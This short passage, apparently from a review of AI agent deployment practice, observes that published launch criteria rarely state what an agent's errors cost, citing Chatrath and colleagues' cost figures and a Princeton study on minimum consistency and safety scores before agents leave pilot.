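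Public launch criteria that state what an error costs are hard to find. Chatrath and colleagues come closest, but their cost figure covers only running the agent and paying reviewers, and they count every wrong verdict equally unless the user adds a limit on severe losses. The Princeton study suggests that firms set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot, but it does not give the scores. A firm that wants error costs in its launch criteria therefore has to set them itself.
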